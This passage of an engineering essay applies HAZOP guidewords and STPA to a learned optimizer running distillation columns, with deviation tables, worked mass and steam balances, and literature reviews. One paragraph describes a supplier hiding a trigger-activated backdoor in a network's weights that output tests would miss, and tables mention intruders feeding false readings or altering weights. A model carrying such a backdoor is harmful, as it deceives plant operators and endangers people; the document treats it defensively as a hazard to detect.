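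### Other lists a team can borrow from

Much earlier, *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly) set out four requirements for a network in a safety-critical role. The network must perform its intended function, behave predictably and repeatably while it learns, tolerate faults in its inputs, and produce no hazardous outputs. *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) listed the ways a network could break each requirement. Its output could jump as the inputs change, be missing, fall outside a safe region, or arrive too late, and further learning could turn a safe output into a hazardous one. This list suits a controller better than HILLS does because it deals with numbers that change over time, as a controller's outputs do.

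Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, wrote guidewords for cars that recognise objects by camera. They kept all eleven standard HAZOP words except "before" and "after", and added "intermittent". Their example is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's software kept reclassifying her and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it could not predict her path. It identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. The guideword "no" might have led a team to this failure, but "intermittent" prompts them to ask about it directly. A controller that keeps switching between two outputs can fail in a similar way.

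Analysts can draw guidewords for training data from work on data safety that predates most learned controllers. *Data Integrity* (Faulkner, 2004) proposed a set of guidewords for data in safety systems. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineers' group, publishes guidance on data safety and released the latest edition in February 2026 (SCSC, 2026). In an earlier edition, SCSC added the guideword "insufficient" and a "Goldilocks" property, meaning that the quantity of data should be neither too big nor too small. The property gives "more" the meaning that it lacks in HILLS. SCSC's review of the guidance for heavily data-driven systems excluded algorithm-level hazards, so a team needs another source for those.

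Slides by Wiggins and Hume (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, list "variability", where the same input gives different outputs, and "drift", where the output changes over time. Neither applies directly to the column's optimizer, which has fixed weights and no randomness. A team can confirm this by replaying a day's readings twice and comparing the targets. However, the column itself drifts as its trays foul and its instruments age, while the model stays the same.

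Some of the terms AI researchers use for failures are too general to serve as deviations. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) treat reward hacking and distributional shift (a difference between conditions in training and in use) as general ways that failures arise, and analysts have to turn them into specific questions. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, one question is whether the same road signs have the same meaning and size. For the column, the team might ask what the optimizer does when a new supplier's feed contains twice as much light material. McDermid and colleagues doubt that "deviation" works as well for general-purpose AI, because a system's scope must be narrow enough for people to say what it is deviating from. The optimizer's scope is easily narrow enough, since it has three outputs and a list of limits.

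Two papers from April 2026 still use the older guidewords. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applies them to the controls of a spillway gate. One of its deviations is "other than" for a false or misleading status display, with stale data as a possible cause and timestamps as one safeguard. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies the SHARD guidewords to a robot's sensing, decisions and movements. It warns that the analysis loses much of its value if the system differs from the analysts' understanding of it. This is a serious problem for a neural network, because analysts' understanding of it comes mostly from tests.

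Lists written specifically for learned process controllers are harder to find. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) criticizes studies of machine learning outside fields such as autonomous vehicles for mostly discussing hazard analysis as a possibility. Some process-safety research instead looks at using AI for hazard analysis. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026), for instance, reviews how AI could help people carry out HAZOP studies. A team studying the column would have to assemble its own list from these sources.

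### Deviations in the inputs

The optimizer's 40 readings are a good place to begin, because instrument engineers already know how most of them fail.

| Guideword | Deviation | Way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No | The reflux flow reading is missing | Check that all 40 readings are present before the model runs |
| More | A tray thermometer reads 5°C high | Compare it with the trays above and below |
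| Less | The level reads low because the liquid is lighter than usual | Compare it with a level gauge that works on another principle |
| Late | An analyser result describes a sample taken 20 minutes ago | Timestamp the sample, not just the message |
| Intermittent | A loose wire makes the pressure reading drop to zero for a minute at a time | Count sudden jumps per hour |
| Invalid | The level reading stays at 55% while the flows show the base filling | Calculate a mass balance |
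| Perturbed | An intruder sends the server false readings | Compare the server's readings with those in the DCS |

The "less" row depends on how the transmitter works. Many level transmitters calculate the level from the weight of the liquid above them. If the liquid becomes 6% lighter than the calibration assumed, a true level of 80% reads as about 75%, and the high-level alarm does not sound. This can happen without any equipment fault, and an unusually light feed could cause both the false reading and the optimizer's poor response to it.

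The mass balance in the "invalid" row would catch the stuck transmitter that left the process HAZOP without a usable alarm, but only if the imbalance is large enough. Suppose each flow figure may be wrong by 1%. With 28 t/h of feed, 22 of reflux, 40 boiling off and 10 leaving as the draw, the errors could add up to

0.28 + 0.22 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 1 t/h

The check can't reliably distinguish a smaller imbalance from meter error. An imbalance of just under 1 t/h would take about two and a half hours to raise the level from 50% to 90%, so the check works best when operators have the least time to respond.

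### Deviations in the model

A model deviation is a fault in the relationship between readings and targets. The developer can look for one by running the model on chosen readings, without using the column.

| Guideword | Deviation | Way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No | The draw target ignores the level | Vary the level reading from 30% to 90% and plot the draw target |
| As well as | The draw target also follows an analyser that has no bearing on it | Vary that analyser's reading alone |
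| More | A change of 0.1°C in one reading moves the reflux target by several t/h | Search for large jumps around readings from the plant logs |
| Late | The calculation takes longer than a minute | Record the time of every calculation |
| Other than | The model gives confident targets for conditions it never met in training | Compare each set of readings with the training envelope |

The "as well as" row covers accidental patterns. If an analyser's reading happened to rise before most feed increases in the simulator, the optimizer may have learned to use that rise as a warning. Moving the sampling point could remove the pattern, and the optimizer would then respond to rises that no longer precede feed increases.

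The level, temperatures and flows in a real column change together, so a test that varies only one reading, such as the level, produces a combination that might never occur in a column without faults. A strange result may therefore reveal little about normal operation. It is more informative about a faulty transmitter, which changes one reading and leaves the other 39 unchanged.

Checking each reading against its own training range misses unfamiliar combinations of readings, so the server should measure how far the whole set lies from the nearest sets used in training.

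### Deviations in the outputs

The outputs are the easiest group to list completely, because the optimizer has only three. This table uses the bottoms draw:

| Guideword | Deviation | Way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No | No new draw target arrives | Watchdog alarm |
| More | The target is 11 t/h when 10 would balance the column, so the half-full base empties in three hours | Mass balance |
| Less | The target is 9 t/h, so the base slowly fills | Mass balance |
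| Reverse | The target falls while the level rises | Compare the two trends over ten minutes |
| Early | The target falls as soon as the feed does, while liquid is still running down the trays | Compare the delay with the time liquid takes to reach the base |
| Late | The target starts to rise at a level of 85% instead of 70% | Record the level at which each correction starts |
| Intermittent | The target goes up one minute and down the next | Count changes of direction per hour |
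| Other than | The draw loop receives the reflux target | Send a test value to each loop |

According to the operators' list of expected behaviour, the optimizer raises the draw once the level passes 70% and is still rising. If the base is filling at 2 t/h, the draw takes about 14 minutes to catch up at its maximum rate of 0.14 t/h per minute, and the level rises another four points in that time. A correction that starts at 70% therefore stops the level at about 74%, while one that starts at 85% stops it at about 89%, one point below the proposed trip. The moves are otherwise identical, so someone who checked only their size would miss the late start.

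"Intermittent" is also easy to underestimate. If the optimizer raises the draw by 0.14 t/h and lowers it again a minute later, each move looks harmless, but the average draw does not change. If the base is filling, the correction therefore never happens.

The reflux and steam targets have the same eight deviations, so the full list has 3 × 8 = 24 rows. At ten minutes a row, a team could discuss them all in four hours.

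These rows still treat the targets one at a time, which is how the process HAZOP could have missed the three small changes that together fill the base. Each target can be right, or wrong in one of eight ways, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations, and only one has all three right. Instead of writing a row for each of the others, the team can add the net flow into the base as a parameter, so that "more net flow" covers every combination that fills the base. For pressure, the team can add the balance between the heat from the steam and the heat that the condenser removes.

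### Deviations in training and updating

HILLS is most useful for this last group, which CHAZOP leaves out. The column's nodes would be the plant logs, the simulator, the reward, the training settings and the release of new versions.

| Guideword | Deviation | Way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Less, or insufficient | The logs contain only a few hours with feed below 25 t/h | Count the hours for each combination of feed and pressure |
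| More | Long periods of steady running hide a poor fit during upsets | Report the simulator's error in upsets separately |
| Part of | The simulator has no liquid on the trays | Ask a process engineer to list what it leaves out |
| Incomplete | The plant's data archive stored a reading only when it changed by more than 1% | Compare a sample with a full record |
| Wrong | A developer enters the pressure penalty as 5 instead of 50 | Have someone else calculate the reward for a few known states |
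| Incapable | The reward cannot score flooded trays | Check every limit in the hazard study against the reward and simulator |
| Perturbed | An intruder alters the logs or the weights | Trace the origin of the logs and check the weights file |
| Late | Engineers replace the trays in March but retrain the model in June | Make a change to the column trigger a review of the model |
| Before | A new version starts running before the team has studied it | Let the server run only approved versions |
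| Reverse | Retraining on a new feed undoes correct behaviour on the old one | Run all the old tests on the new version |

The "more" row concerns the proportion of normal to upset data. Two years of readings at one a minute make about 1.05 million records. If the column spent 20 hours of that time in serious upsets, only 1,200 records, or about 0.1% of the total, would come from upsets. Even if the simulator's error were ten times as large during upsets as in normal running, the average error would rise by only 1%, so a developer who reported just the average would still see an excellent fit.

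The last row adapts a requirement from Kurd and Kelly, who wanted assurance that a network that keeps learning in service would not forget valid behaviour. The optimizer's weights change only with a new version, so its engineers can check for forgetting before a release and keep the old version if the new one fails.

Some rows overlap. "Part of" and "incapable" both lead to the missing liquid on the trays, the first through the simulator and the second through the reward. Molloy and McDermid suggest noting when a guideword gives the same result as an earlier one, which keeps the work manageable. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that results may be questionable when a study has too many or too few guidewords. A team could reasonably drop "incomplete" or "invalid" after a trial session if it kept duplicating rows from other guidewords.

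### What the team can list and what it cannot

The 24 output deviations describe what the optimizer might do wrong, but not the conditions in which it would do so. The team would have to find those conditions by running the model, and there are far too many to try. If each of the 40 readings can be low, normal or high, the number of different contexts is

3⁴⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹

A computer that ran the model a million times a second would need about 385,000 years to try every combination of three levels per input. Even that search could miss a fault, because three levels are coarse and the optimizer might go wrong only when the base level is between 71% and 73%.

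Most of these contexts cannot occur on a healthy column because the readings are related. The 22 temperatures, for example, depend largely on pressure and composition. Suppose six underlying conditions, such as feed rate and cooling, determined all 40 readings. Three levels of each would give 729 contexts, and with 24 output deviations the worksheet would have 17,496 rows. At five minutes a row, the team would need about 36 working weeks to complete it. Reducing the readings to six conditions also fails when an instrument is faulty, because the readings are then no longer consistent with one another.

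A computer can work through 729 contexts in moments, but somebody still has to decide which of the resulting targets are wrong. For the base level, they can use the mass balance to decide. For purity, or for the best response to a partial loss of cooling, there may be no simple rule, and two experienced operators might disagree.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate reliability without trying every input. They combine how often different inputs occur in use with evidence of how the model responds to small changes in them. This puts most of the effort into conditions the system will actually meet. But their method is for classifiers, where a small change in the image should not change the answer. A controller's targets should change with its readings, so the study team would first have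 to decide how much change is acceptable. The method also gives little weight to rare upsets, although they may cause most of the harm.

Qi and colleagues say that HILLS aims to cover all potential hazards exhaustively. A team can list nearly every kind of output deviation, but not every context in which one occurs. It doesn't always need the contexts. For example, if the draw is too low, the base fills regardless of what led the optimizer to that target, and a high-level trip with its own transmitter works in every case. The team does need the contexts to estimate how often the trip will have to act, or to find the cases where the same fault also disables an alarm.

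### Whether to look inside the network

At the inner-ML level of HILLS, analysts examine the structure of the network itself. They treat each layer as a node if the model has up to five layers, and group the layers of larger models into blocks, such as the one that extracts features from an image. Qi and colleagues argue that a team should include this level because a network may still perform badly after a thorough study of its development, for example because its layers fail to extract features accurately. They add that explainable-AI methods, which estimate how much each part of a network contributed to an output, may help to locate the fault.

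The paper's six rows for this level, all for feature extraction, give this argument little support. Their remedies are to use more layers, trace the fault with explainable AI, change the size of the image patches that a layer examines, choose a better learning rate, reconsider a layer that shrinks the image, and choose a different type of such layer. Tracing is a way of finding the fault. The other five are design or training choices, and the hyperparameter node at the lifecycle level could already cover them. A developer who saw the vehicle mistake a rock for its dock would probably try the same things. None of the six remedies gives the vehicle a new safeguard, whereas the system-level rows led to a second sensor and a safe distance to keep when uncertain.

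For the column's optimizer, the inner level has a more basic problem, which is that its units have no stated design intent. Suppose its network has two inner layers of 64 units. Applying eight guidewords to each unit would give 1,024 rows, with entries such as "more output from unit 37". A HAZOP deviation is a departure from the design intent, and nobody stated what unit 37 was meant to do. Kurd and Kelly describe the behaviour of ordinary networks as scattered incomprehensibly across the weights. IET's *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety* makes a similar point, that AI is difficult to deconstruct, which makes traditional top-down and bottom-up analysis problematic. A small network that turns 40 numbers into three may not even have blocks with a rough purpose, as an image network does.

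The objection is weaker if the engineers design the network so that its parts have meanings. Kurd and colleagues proposed "hybrid" networks, which start from rules written by experts, refine them through training, and let the engineers extract the revised rules afterwards. Analysts can then ask what happens if training adds, removes or reverses a condition. For example, if training removed "high" from the rule "if the level is high and rising, raise the draw", the optimizer would raise the draw whenever the level rose, even in a nearly empty base. The team could forbid that change before training begins, a safeguard that a list of output deviations would not suggest. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) applied this approach to a simulated jet engine. Such constraints may reduce performance, and engineers would have to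 choose this kind of network at the start because they could not add the rules to a finished one.

With an ordinary network, a team can leave the internal parts out of the HAZOP nodes and instead ask the developer a few questions about the network's structure. One is whether any reading has no effect on the targets. If every weight leading from the level reading is zero, the draw target cannot respond to the level under any conditions, whereas a test would show this only for the conditions tried. Another is how the targets behave far outside the training envelope. Some common types of unit make the outputs continue in straight lines, so the targets will often reach their clamps. Others make the outputs flatten out, which could leave the draw at a plausible but wrong value that no clamp would stop.

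If the weights came from an outside supplier, a third question is whether the supplier hid a backdoor, a response that appears only when the readings contain a particular trigger. Output tests would probably miss it unless someone guessed the trigger. Qi and colleagues suggest using explainable AI to find backdoors, and this is the best reason they give for looking inside the network. They also allow analysts to skip the inner level once they have found and dealt with every hazard at the other levels. No team can know that it has found every hazard, so the decision has to depend on whether analysing the inner level is likely to lead to any new action.

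## Studying an optimizer that acts on several parts of the plant

The optimizer has so far run a single column, which a HAZOP team can study as one node. If it also ran other units, it could divide steam and feed between them, but its targets would span several of the nodes that the team studies separately.

### Why a HAZOP divides the plant

A team divides a plant into nodes because it cannot state a useful design intent for the whole plant at once. According to the 2001 edition of IEC's HAZOP standard, complex or hazardous systems need small nodes, while larger nodes save time on simple systems. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, says teams usually work line by line. The leader makes a node of each main pipe into the first vessel, then the vessel itself, then each pipe out of it, and moves on to the next vessel. Primatech expects different ways of dividing a plant to give equivalent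 results, but says nobody has proved this empirically.

In a hazard and operability study, the team examines each part of the plant individually, so it can miss serious hazards that involve several parts interacting. The team can compensate by carrying the effects of each deviation forward into the next node, but IEC says this is "frequently not done" in practice.

A water tank collapsed after operators used its overflow to control the level. According to Crawley, the tank shared a vent line with a second tank, and water collecting at a low point in that line could block it and stop air from entering the tank. The investigators worked this out only when they applied HAZOP guidewords to all the linked drawings together. Crawley thinks a HAZOP would probably not have found the problem beforehand.

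### A second column on the same steam header

Suppose the optimizer also controls a second column, B, with the same flows, ranges and clamps as the first, now called column A. The optimizer reads 80 measurements and sets six targets: steam, reflux and bottoms draw for each column. One boiler supplies steam to both columns through a header, a large pipe that feeds several users. The header also feeds a stripper, which boils dissolved butane out of a liquid before the liquid goes to a storage tank at atmospheric pressure. The optimizer neither controls nor measures the stripper, and its simulator holds the header pressure constant.

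A conventional HAZOP would have separate nodes for the two columns, the header and the stripper. "Optimizer sets the wrong target" would appear on column A's worksheet as a cause of more steam, and again on column B's worksheet as if unrelated. On the header's worksheet, the obvious causes of low pressure are a boiler fault and a leak. No worksheet would include both columns taking more steam at the same time unless somebody happened to think of it.

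With two independent steam loops, the team could reasonably leave this out. If each loop fails high once in ten years and operators take a day to correct it, the two failures overlap at a rate of

2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × (1/365) ≈ 0.00005 a year

or about once in 18,000 years. But an optimizer that raises both targets is a single cause, so this calculation does not apply to it.

The cause of a problem in one column can also lie in another. A single network receives all 80 readings, so a stuck level transmitter on column A might change the steam target for column B. A team studying column B would normally look for causes among column B's own instruments.

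### Critiques of HAZOP and whole-plant methods

Practitioners have long complained about this limit. The weaknesses of HAZOP listed in a critique by Paul Baybutt, which Primatech summarises, include its treatment of multiple deviations and of how deviations spread. *Beyond HAZOP* (2018), a conference paper, argues that a "divide and conquer" approach makes studies easier to plan but lets important common-cause scenarios be overlooked. It says teams commonly miss the loss of a plant-wide service, the transfer of risk between places, and "concurrent safe states".

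Dividing the plant can also make a team analyse the same fault twice. In *Process hazard analysis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked at a HAZOP report on a unit that removes oxygen from seawater. One row covered a lack of methanol flow and another covered a low temperature, although both could follow from the same pump failure. For the optimizer, repeated rows would waste time. More seriously, the team could credit a safeguard in each row without considering the same error's effects elsewhere.

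Wu and Lind (2018), in *Management of System Complexity in HAZOP for the Oil & Gas Industry*, suggest grouping equipment by function, since boundaries based on equipment may separate parts that do one job. That paper and *Analyzing hazards in process systems using multilevel flow modelling* both use multilevel flow modelling, which describes a plant as linked flows of mass and energy so that software can trace a deviation back to its causes and forward to its consequences across the whole plant. Using their model of a pilot water treatment plant, Wu and Lind found that low pressure upstream could cause low pressure in a separator, which the conventional study had missed. A node boundary could easily hide such a cause, but they compared the methods on only this one deviation. The technique is insufficient by itself for computer-aided analysis of causes and consequences, according to the second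 paper.

Results from other software vary widely. *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*, a review of about twenty years of attempts to automate HAZOP, reports that only 10% to 30% of the scenarios from one program were correct and useful. Other developers claim much better results. Pasman and Rogers (2016), in *How Can We Improve HAZOP, Our Old Work Horse, and Do More*, found no systematic comparison between these programs and human teams.

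Many of these programs also use terms such as "high" and "low" instead of quantities. This is enough to show that extra steam to a column could lower the header pressure, but not whether the boiler can supply extra steam to only one column at a time.

### Procedures for studying joint effects

The simplest option is to add a separate node for the optimizer. Primatech uses "global nodes" for problems that affect several parts of a plant, such as a power cut, and for failures with causes in more than one node. The design intent for the optimizer's node might be to keep both columns within their limits without taking more steam than the header can spare. Primatech allows four to six hours, or more, for a large or complex node. The team could instead merge the columns, header and stripper into one "super node", but Primatech warns that this complicates the analysis and may cause the team to miss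 scenarios.

Before the meeting, a control engineer and a process engineer can draw up a matrix with the optimizer's targets down the side and the plant's nodes along the top, then mark the nodes each target can affect. This takes an hour or two for six targets and a handful of nodes, but 60 targets and 50 nodes would need 3,000 entries, which would take more than a working week at a minute each.

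The team also needs to review shared utilities, such as steam, cooling water and instrument air. For each utility, someone lists the users, their normal and maximum demands, and the available supply. Finding reliable figures may take longer than discussing them. This review is easy to drop when time runs short. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP Failure*, advises leaders to set priorities in that case, and his example puts the main process first and steam and cooling water later. That order makes sense for many plants, but if an optimizer sets steam targets, the team has reason to review the steam header earlier.

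Recycles, where material returns to an earlier part of the plant, need similar attention because a small change can build up. If 80% of any extra material comes back on each pass, an extra 0.1 t/h eventually becomes

0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5 t/h

A team that follows the change only once around the loop would underestimate it by a large factor.

Simulation can show how joint moves develop over time. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Taking safety to the next level* recommends dynamic simulation alongside HAZOP to find how quickly and in which direction a process moves after a failure. On this plant, the header and stripper would first have to be added to the model. *Beyond HAZOP and LOPA*, in which BASF, Celanese, Dow and Eastman explain when they go beyond the standard methods, warns that advanced tools often cost more and need more time and expertise, so it makes sense to complete the matrix and the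 utility review first, then simulate the combinations that still look doubtful.

### From 728 combinations to twelve

If each of the six targets can be high, normal or low, the number of abnormal combinations is

3⁶ − 1 = 728

The conventional study of Wu and Lind's pilot plant took 13 people two days and covered 60 deviations. At that rate, 728 combinations would take about 24 working days. Pasman and Rogers say the HAZOP of a whole plant takes one to eight weeks, so few companies would spend 24 days on one controller.

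The matrix for the two columns looks like this:

| Target | Column A | Column B | Steam header and stripper | Cooling water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam to A | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reflux in A | Yes | No | No | No |
| Draw from A | Yes | No | No | No |
| Steam to B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reflux in B | No | Yes | No | No |
| Draw from B | No | Yes | No | No |

Steam appears under cooling water because the condensers must remove the heat the steam adds. Each column's reflux and draw targets affect only that column, so the columns can affect each other only through their steam targets.

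Column A's three targets have 3³ − 1 = 26 abnormal combinations, and so do column B's. Another four have both steam targets wrong and everything else normal: both high, both low, or one high and the other low, in either order. This gives

26 + 26 + 4 = 56

The other 672 combinations put together effects that the team has already studied separately. At the pilot plant's rate, 56 rows would take about two days.

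The team can shorten the list again by using the same balances it used for jointly wrong targets within one column. Each column then has four rows, for more or less net flow into the base and more or less heat than the condenser removes. Adding the four steam combinations brings the list to 12 rows, which a team could discuss in half a day.

The utility review shows which steam combinations deserve the most time. The boiler can supply 22 t/h.

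| Steam user | Normal demand | Greatest demand | Does the optimizer set it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column A | 8 t/h | 10 t/h | Yes |
| Column B | 8 t/h | 10 t/h | Yes |
| Stripper | 3 t/h | 3 t/h | No |
| Total | 19 t/h | 23 t/h | |

If only one column goes to its upper clamp, total demand is 21 t/h, which the boiler can supply. If one goes high and the other low, the total is 17 t/h. If both go low, demand falls to 11 t/h, but the clamps spread the change over more than half an hour, so the boiler has time to follow. Demand exceeds supply only when both columns go high.

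### Both columns take more steam

Suppose a lighter feed arrives at both columns. In each one, the optimizer raises the steam from 8 to 10 t/h and the reflux from 22 to 29, and lowers the draw from 10 to 7. The balance for each base is

28 + 29 − (5 × 10) − 7 = 0

Both levels stay at 50%. If the cooling water can handle the extra vapour, the pressures stay normal too, so neither column has a deviation in level or pressure. Each column makes 21 t/h of top product instead of 18, which increases the reward if the product meets its specification.

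The reflux target has to change the most relative to its clamp and needs 24 moves, one a minute. If all the targets move in step, the boiler's spare 3 t/h runs out after about 18 minutes and the header pressure starts to fall. The columns' flow loops then open their steam valves further, so each column still gets its full target. The stripper's valve is already fully open. By the 24th minute, the columns are taking 20 t/h and the stripper gets the remaining 2 t/h, a third less than it needs.

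With less heat, the stripper leaves butane in the liquid. The butane boils off in the storage tank, and flammable vapour can escape from the tank's vent. Every part has worked as designed, as in the Moerdijk explosion. Leveson argues that losses without a failed part are becoming more common.

The usual responses do not help much. Switching the optimizer off leaves all six targets where they are, so the shortage continues. If an operator then cuts the steam to both columns back to 8 t/h but leaves the reflux and draw alone, the balance for each base becomes

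28 + 29 − (5 × 8) − 7 = 10 t/h

and both levels reach 90% in about 14 minutes. The operator has rescued the stripper by starting to overfill two columns, which fits what *Beyond HAZOP* calls transference of risk. The emergency procedure therefore has to cover all six targets.

The team could record an action to limit the two steam targets to a combined 19 t/h, which leaves 3 t/h for the stripper. The DCS could enforce this combined limit, whereas the existing clamps limit each target separately. The team should also ask for a low-pressure alarm on the header and for protection that keeps the stripper's liquid out of the tank when the stripper is too cold.

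### What the pruning can miss

Somebody has to check each "No" in the matrix. If the draw from column A fed column B, for example, four targets would affect column B, and its combinations would increase from 26 to 3⁴ − 1 = 80. Engineers who fill in the matrix from drawings can miss connections that are not obvious in them, such as the low point in the vent line between Crawley's tanks.

The 672 discarded combinations could matter if two upsets are worse together than apart. For example, the pressure trips on both columns could act at the same moment. Each trip makes its own column safe by closing the steam valve, but together they cut steam demand on the header by at least 16 t/h in seconds, and the boiler may not be able to reduce its output that fast. This could be one of the "concurrent safe states" that *Beyond HAZOP* says teams miss.

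Replacing the 26 combinations in each column with four balances also loses information. In the worked example, the net flow into each base is zero, but the trays have to handle about a third more reflux and a quarter more vapour. The extra load could flood the trays, and neither the balances nor the optimizer's simulator would show the flooding.

The count also assumes that the rest of the plant is normal. If a boiler fault cuts the supply to 20 t/h, the stripper loses steam when each column takes more than 8.5 t/h, a flow that a team would be unlikely to call "high". The combined limit of 19 t/h would then be too high. The rows also omit timing, so a team could overlook an optimizer that raises and lowers both steam targets together every few minutes while their averages stay normal.

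A team can check its pruning by drawing 30 of the discarded combinations at random and studying them for a day. If 5% of the 672 were hazardous in a way that the shorter list missed, the sample would include at least one of them about four times in five. If only one were, the sample would include it less than one time in twenty.

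## Applying system-theoretic process analysis to a learned optimizer

The guideword lists and the matrix of targets and nodes both start from something abnormal, such as a low draw or a high steam flow. STPA starts from the losses that the plant's owners won't accept and works back to the commands that could cause them. Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook (2018) divides the method into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and write loss scenarios. The single column is enough to try all four steps on a learned controller.

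### Losses and hazards

For the column, the losses might be injury or death, damage to equipment, a release of flammable material, and lost production. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in worst-case conditions. The column might have four:

- H1: the pressure exceeds the column's design pressure;
- H2: liquid rises from the base onto the trays;
- H3: the base runs dry;
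- H4: off-specification product leaves the column.

The list of hazards omits "the level transmitter sticks" because that is a cause, and Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. They also warn people trained in other methods against writing hazards as deviations from a specified function, since the specification may be wrong. The column's reward is an example of a wrong specification, because an overfull base did not deviate from it.

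Leveson and Thomas suggest combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. With a language model's help, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* lists 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for a program that recommends hiking trails, then merges the hazards into 50.

Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "liquid must not rise onto the trays". Analysts can also write a constraint for when the hazard happens anyway, such as "if liquid reaches the trays, the plant must detect it and drain it". The team then has to identify which instrument would detect the liquid. The level transmitter reads 100% whether the liquid is just below the trays or well above them. A growing pressure difference between the base and the top of the column would be a better sign, so the team should check whether the column's four pressure readings can show this difference and whether it triggers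 an alarm.

### The control structure

A control structure is a diagram with the highest authority at the top. Commands go down and feedback comes up. For the column, the same information fits in a table:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Optimizer | Reward, training settings, new versions | Plant logs, test results |
| Operators | Optimizer | Automatic, advisory or off | Current targets and mode |
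| Operators | DCS loops | Targets entered by hand | Readings and alarms |
| Optimizer | DCS loops | Steam, reflux and draw targets | 40 readings every minute |
| DCS loops | Column | Valve positions | Flows and pressure |
| Safety system | Column | Trip that shuts off the steam | Its own pressure measurement |

The table lists what each controller can send and receive, but commands may not take effect and feedback may be wrong. Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing a control structure can make some flaws obvious, and this one has at least two.

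The operators expect the optimizer to leave the steam target at 4 t/h after a steam trip until someone restarts it, but none of the optimizer's 40 readings shows that the trip has acted. The model would have to infer the trip from a steam flow of zero, and its training envelope stops at 5.5 bar, below the pressure at which the trip acts.

The other flaw is in the developers' row. If operators keep switching the optimizer off during heavy rain, the logs may record the change of mode but not the reason. To fix this, operators would note the reason each time and a named developer would read the notes.

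In advisory mode, operators enter the column's targets by hand, but if their managers expect them to enter whatever the optimizer suggests, the optimizer is controlling the column through them. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, including an alarm for sepsis in premature babies, and similarly drew two control structures for the alarm. In one, physicians may ignore the alarm, so it only gives them feedback. In the other, the hospital requires them to use it, so it sits above them as a controller.

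### Unsafe control actions for the steam target

The description of an unsafe control action includes the controller, the command, how the command is wrong, the context and the resulting hazard. Leveson and Thomas identify four ways a command can be wrong, and the table shows them for the optimizer's steam target.

| Heading | What the optimizer does | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not lower the target when the condenser has lost part of its cooling | H1 |
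| Not given | Does not raise the target when the feed is 32 t/h, the reflux is 22 and the draw is at its 12 t/h clamp | H2 |
| Given | Raises the target when the pressure is above 4.5 bar | H1 |
| Given | Lowers the target when more liquid is already entering the base than leaving it | H2 |
| Given | Raises the target when the level is below 30% and falling | H3 |
| Given | Lowers the target by 0.5 t/h when the loss of cooling calls for 2 t/h | H1 |
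| Wrong time or order | Starts lowering the target ten minutes after the pressure passes 4.5 bar | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | Lowers the target before the reflux target when both have to fall | H2 |
| Wrong time or order | Raises the target after a steam trip, before an operator has restarted the column | H1 |
| Wrong duration | Stops lowering the target while the pressure is still rising | H1 |
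| Wrong duration | Keeps lowering the target after the pressure has recovered | H2, H4 |

The fourth row includes the three small changes that slowly fill the base. One row covers every combination that leaves surplus liquid, because the context can include the other targets.

The context has to be the true state of the plant, such as "when the level is 90%". "When the optimizer reads a level of 55%" is a cause and belongs in the last step. This rule suits a network because the team can fill in the whole table without knowing how the model works.

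Leveson and Thomas apply the duration heading only to commands that continue over time. Each steam target is a separate message, but a correction can take 30 or more messages, so it makes sense to treat the correction as one continuous command. A team that treats each message separately would record the same faults as messages that come too early or too late.

Reversing a row gives a constraint on the optimizer, and a calculation can supply the number. Suppose the condenser loses a quarter of its cooling, and the pressure climbs by 0.05 bar a minute until the steam falls from 8 to 6 t/h. At 0.12 t/h a minute, that takes about 17 minutes. If the rate of climb falls in proportion to the excess steam, the pressure rises during the correction by

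½ × 0.05 × 16.7 ≈ 0.42 bar

If the correction starts at 4.5 bar, the pressure therefore peaks at about 4.92 bar. If it starts one minute late, the peak is 4.97 bar, and if it starts two minutes late, the peak is 5.02 bar, above the 5 bar limit. The constraint is that the optimizer must start lowering the steam within one minute of the pressure passing 4.5 bar, which allows one missed move.

The effect of the row on order can also be calculated. Cutting the steam by 1 t/h and the reflux by 5 t/h leaves the base in balance at the end. If both targets start to fall together, the level rises by about 6 points during the change, because the steam correction finishes first. If the optimizer completes the steam cut before it starts cutting the reflux, the level rises by about 17 points. Starting from 75%, that would take the level past 90%, even though every move was within its clamp and the final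 targets were correct.

Leveson and Thomas describe their four categories as provably complete. That applies to the ways a command can be wrong, but not to the contexts, which still depend on what the process engineers think of. Analyzing reflux and draw in the same way would add perhaps 20 more rows. The table also needs rows for the operators' commands, such as switching the optimizer off while the base is filling without entering a higher draw.

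### Writing the loss scenarios

For the loss scenarios, Leveson and Thomas trace unsafe commands to a failure of the controller, a flawed control algorithm, an unsafe command from another controller, or an inadequate process model, which often results from wrong or missing feedback. For the first row of the steam table, where the optimizer does not lower the target after a loss of cooling, the team might write:

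| Source of the problem | Scenario | How the team can check |
|---|---|---|
| Controller failure | The server loses power and the last steam target stays | Cut the power in a test |
| Wrong feedback | The line to the pressure transmitter blocks and the reading stays at 4 bar | Compare it with the other pressure readings |
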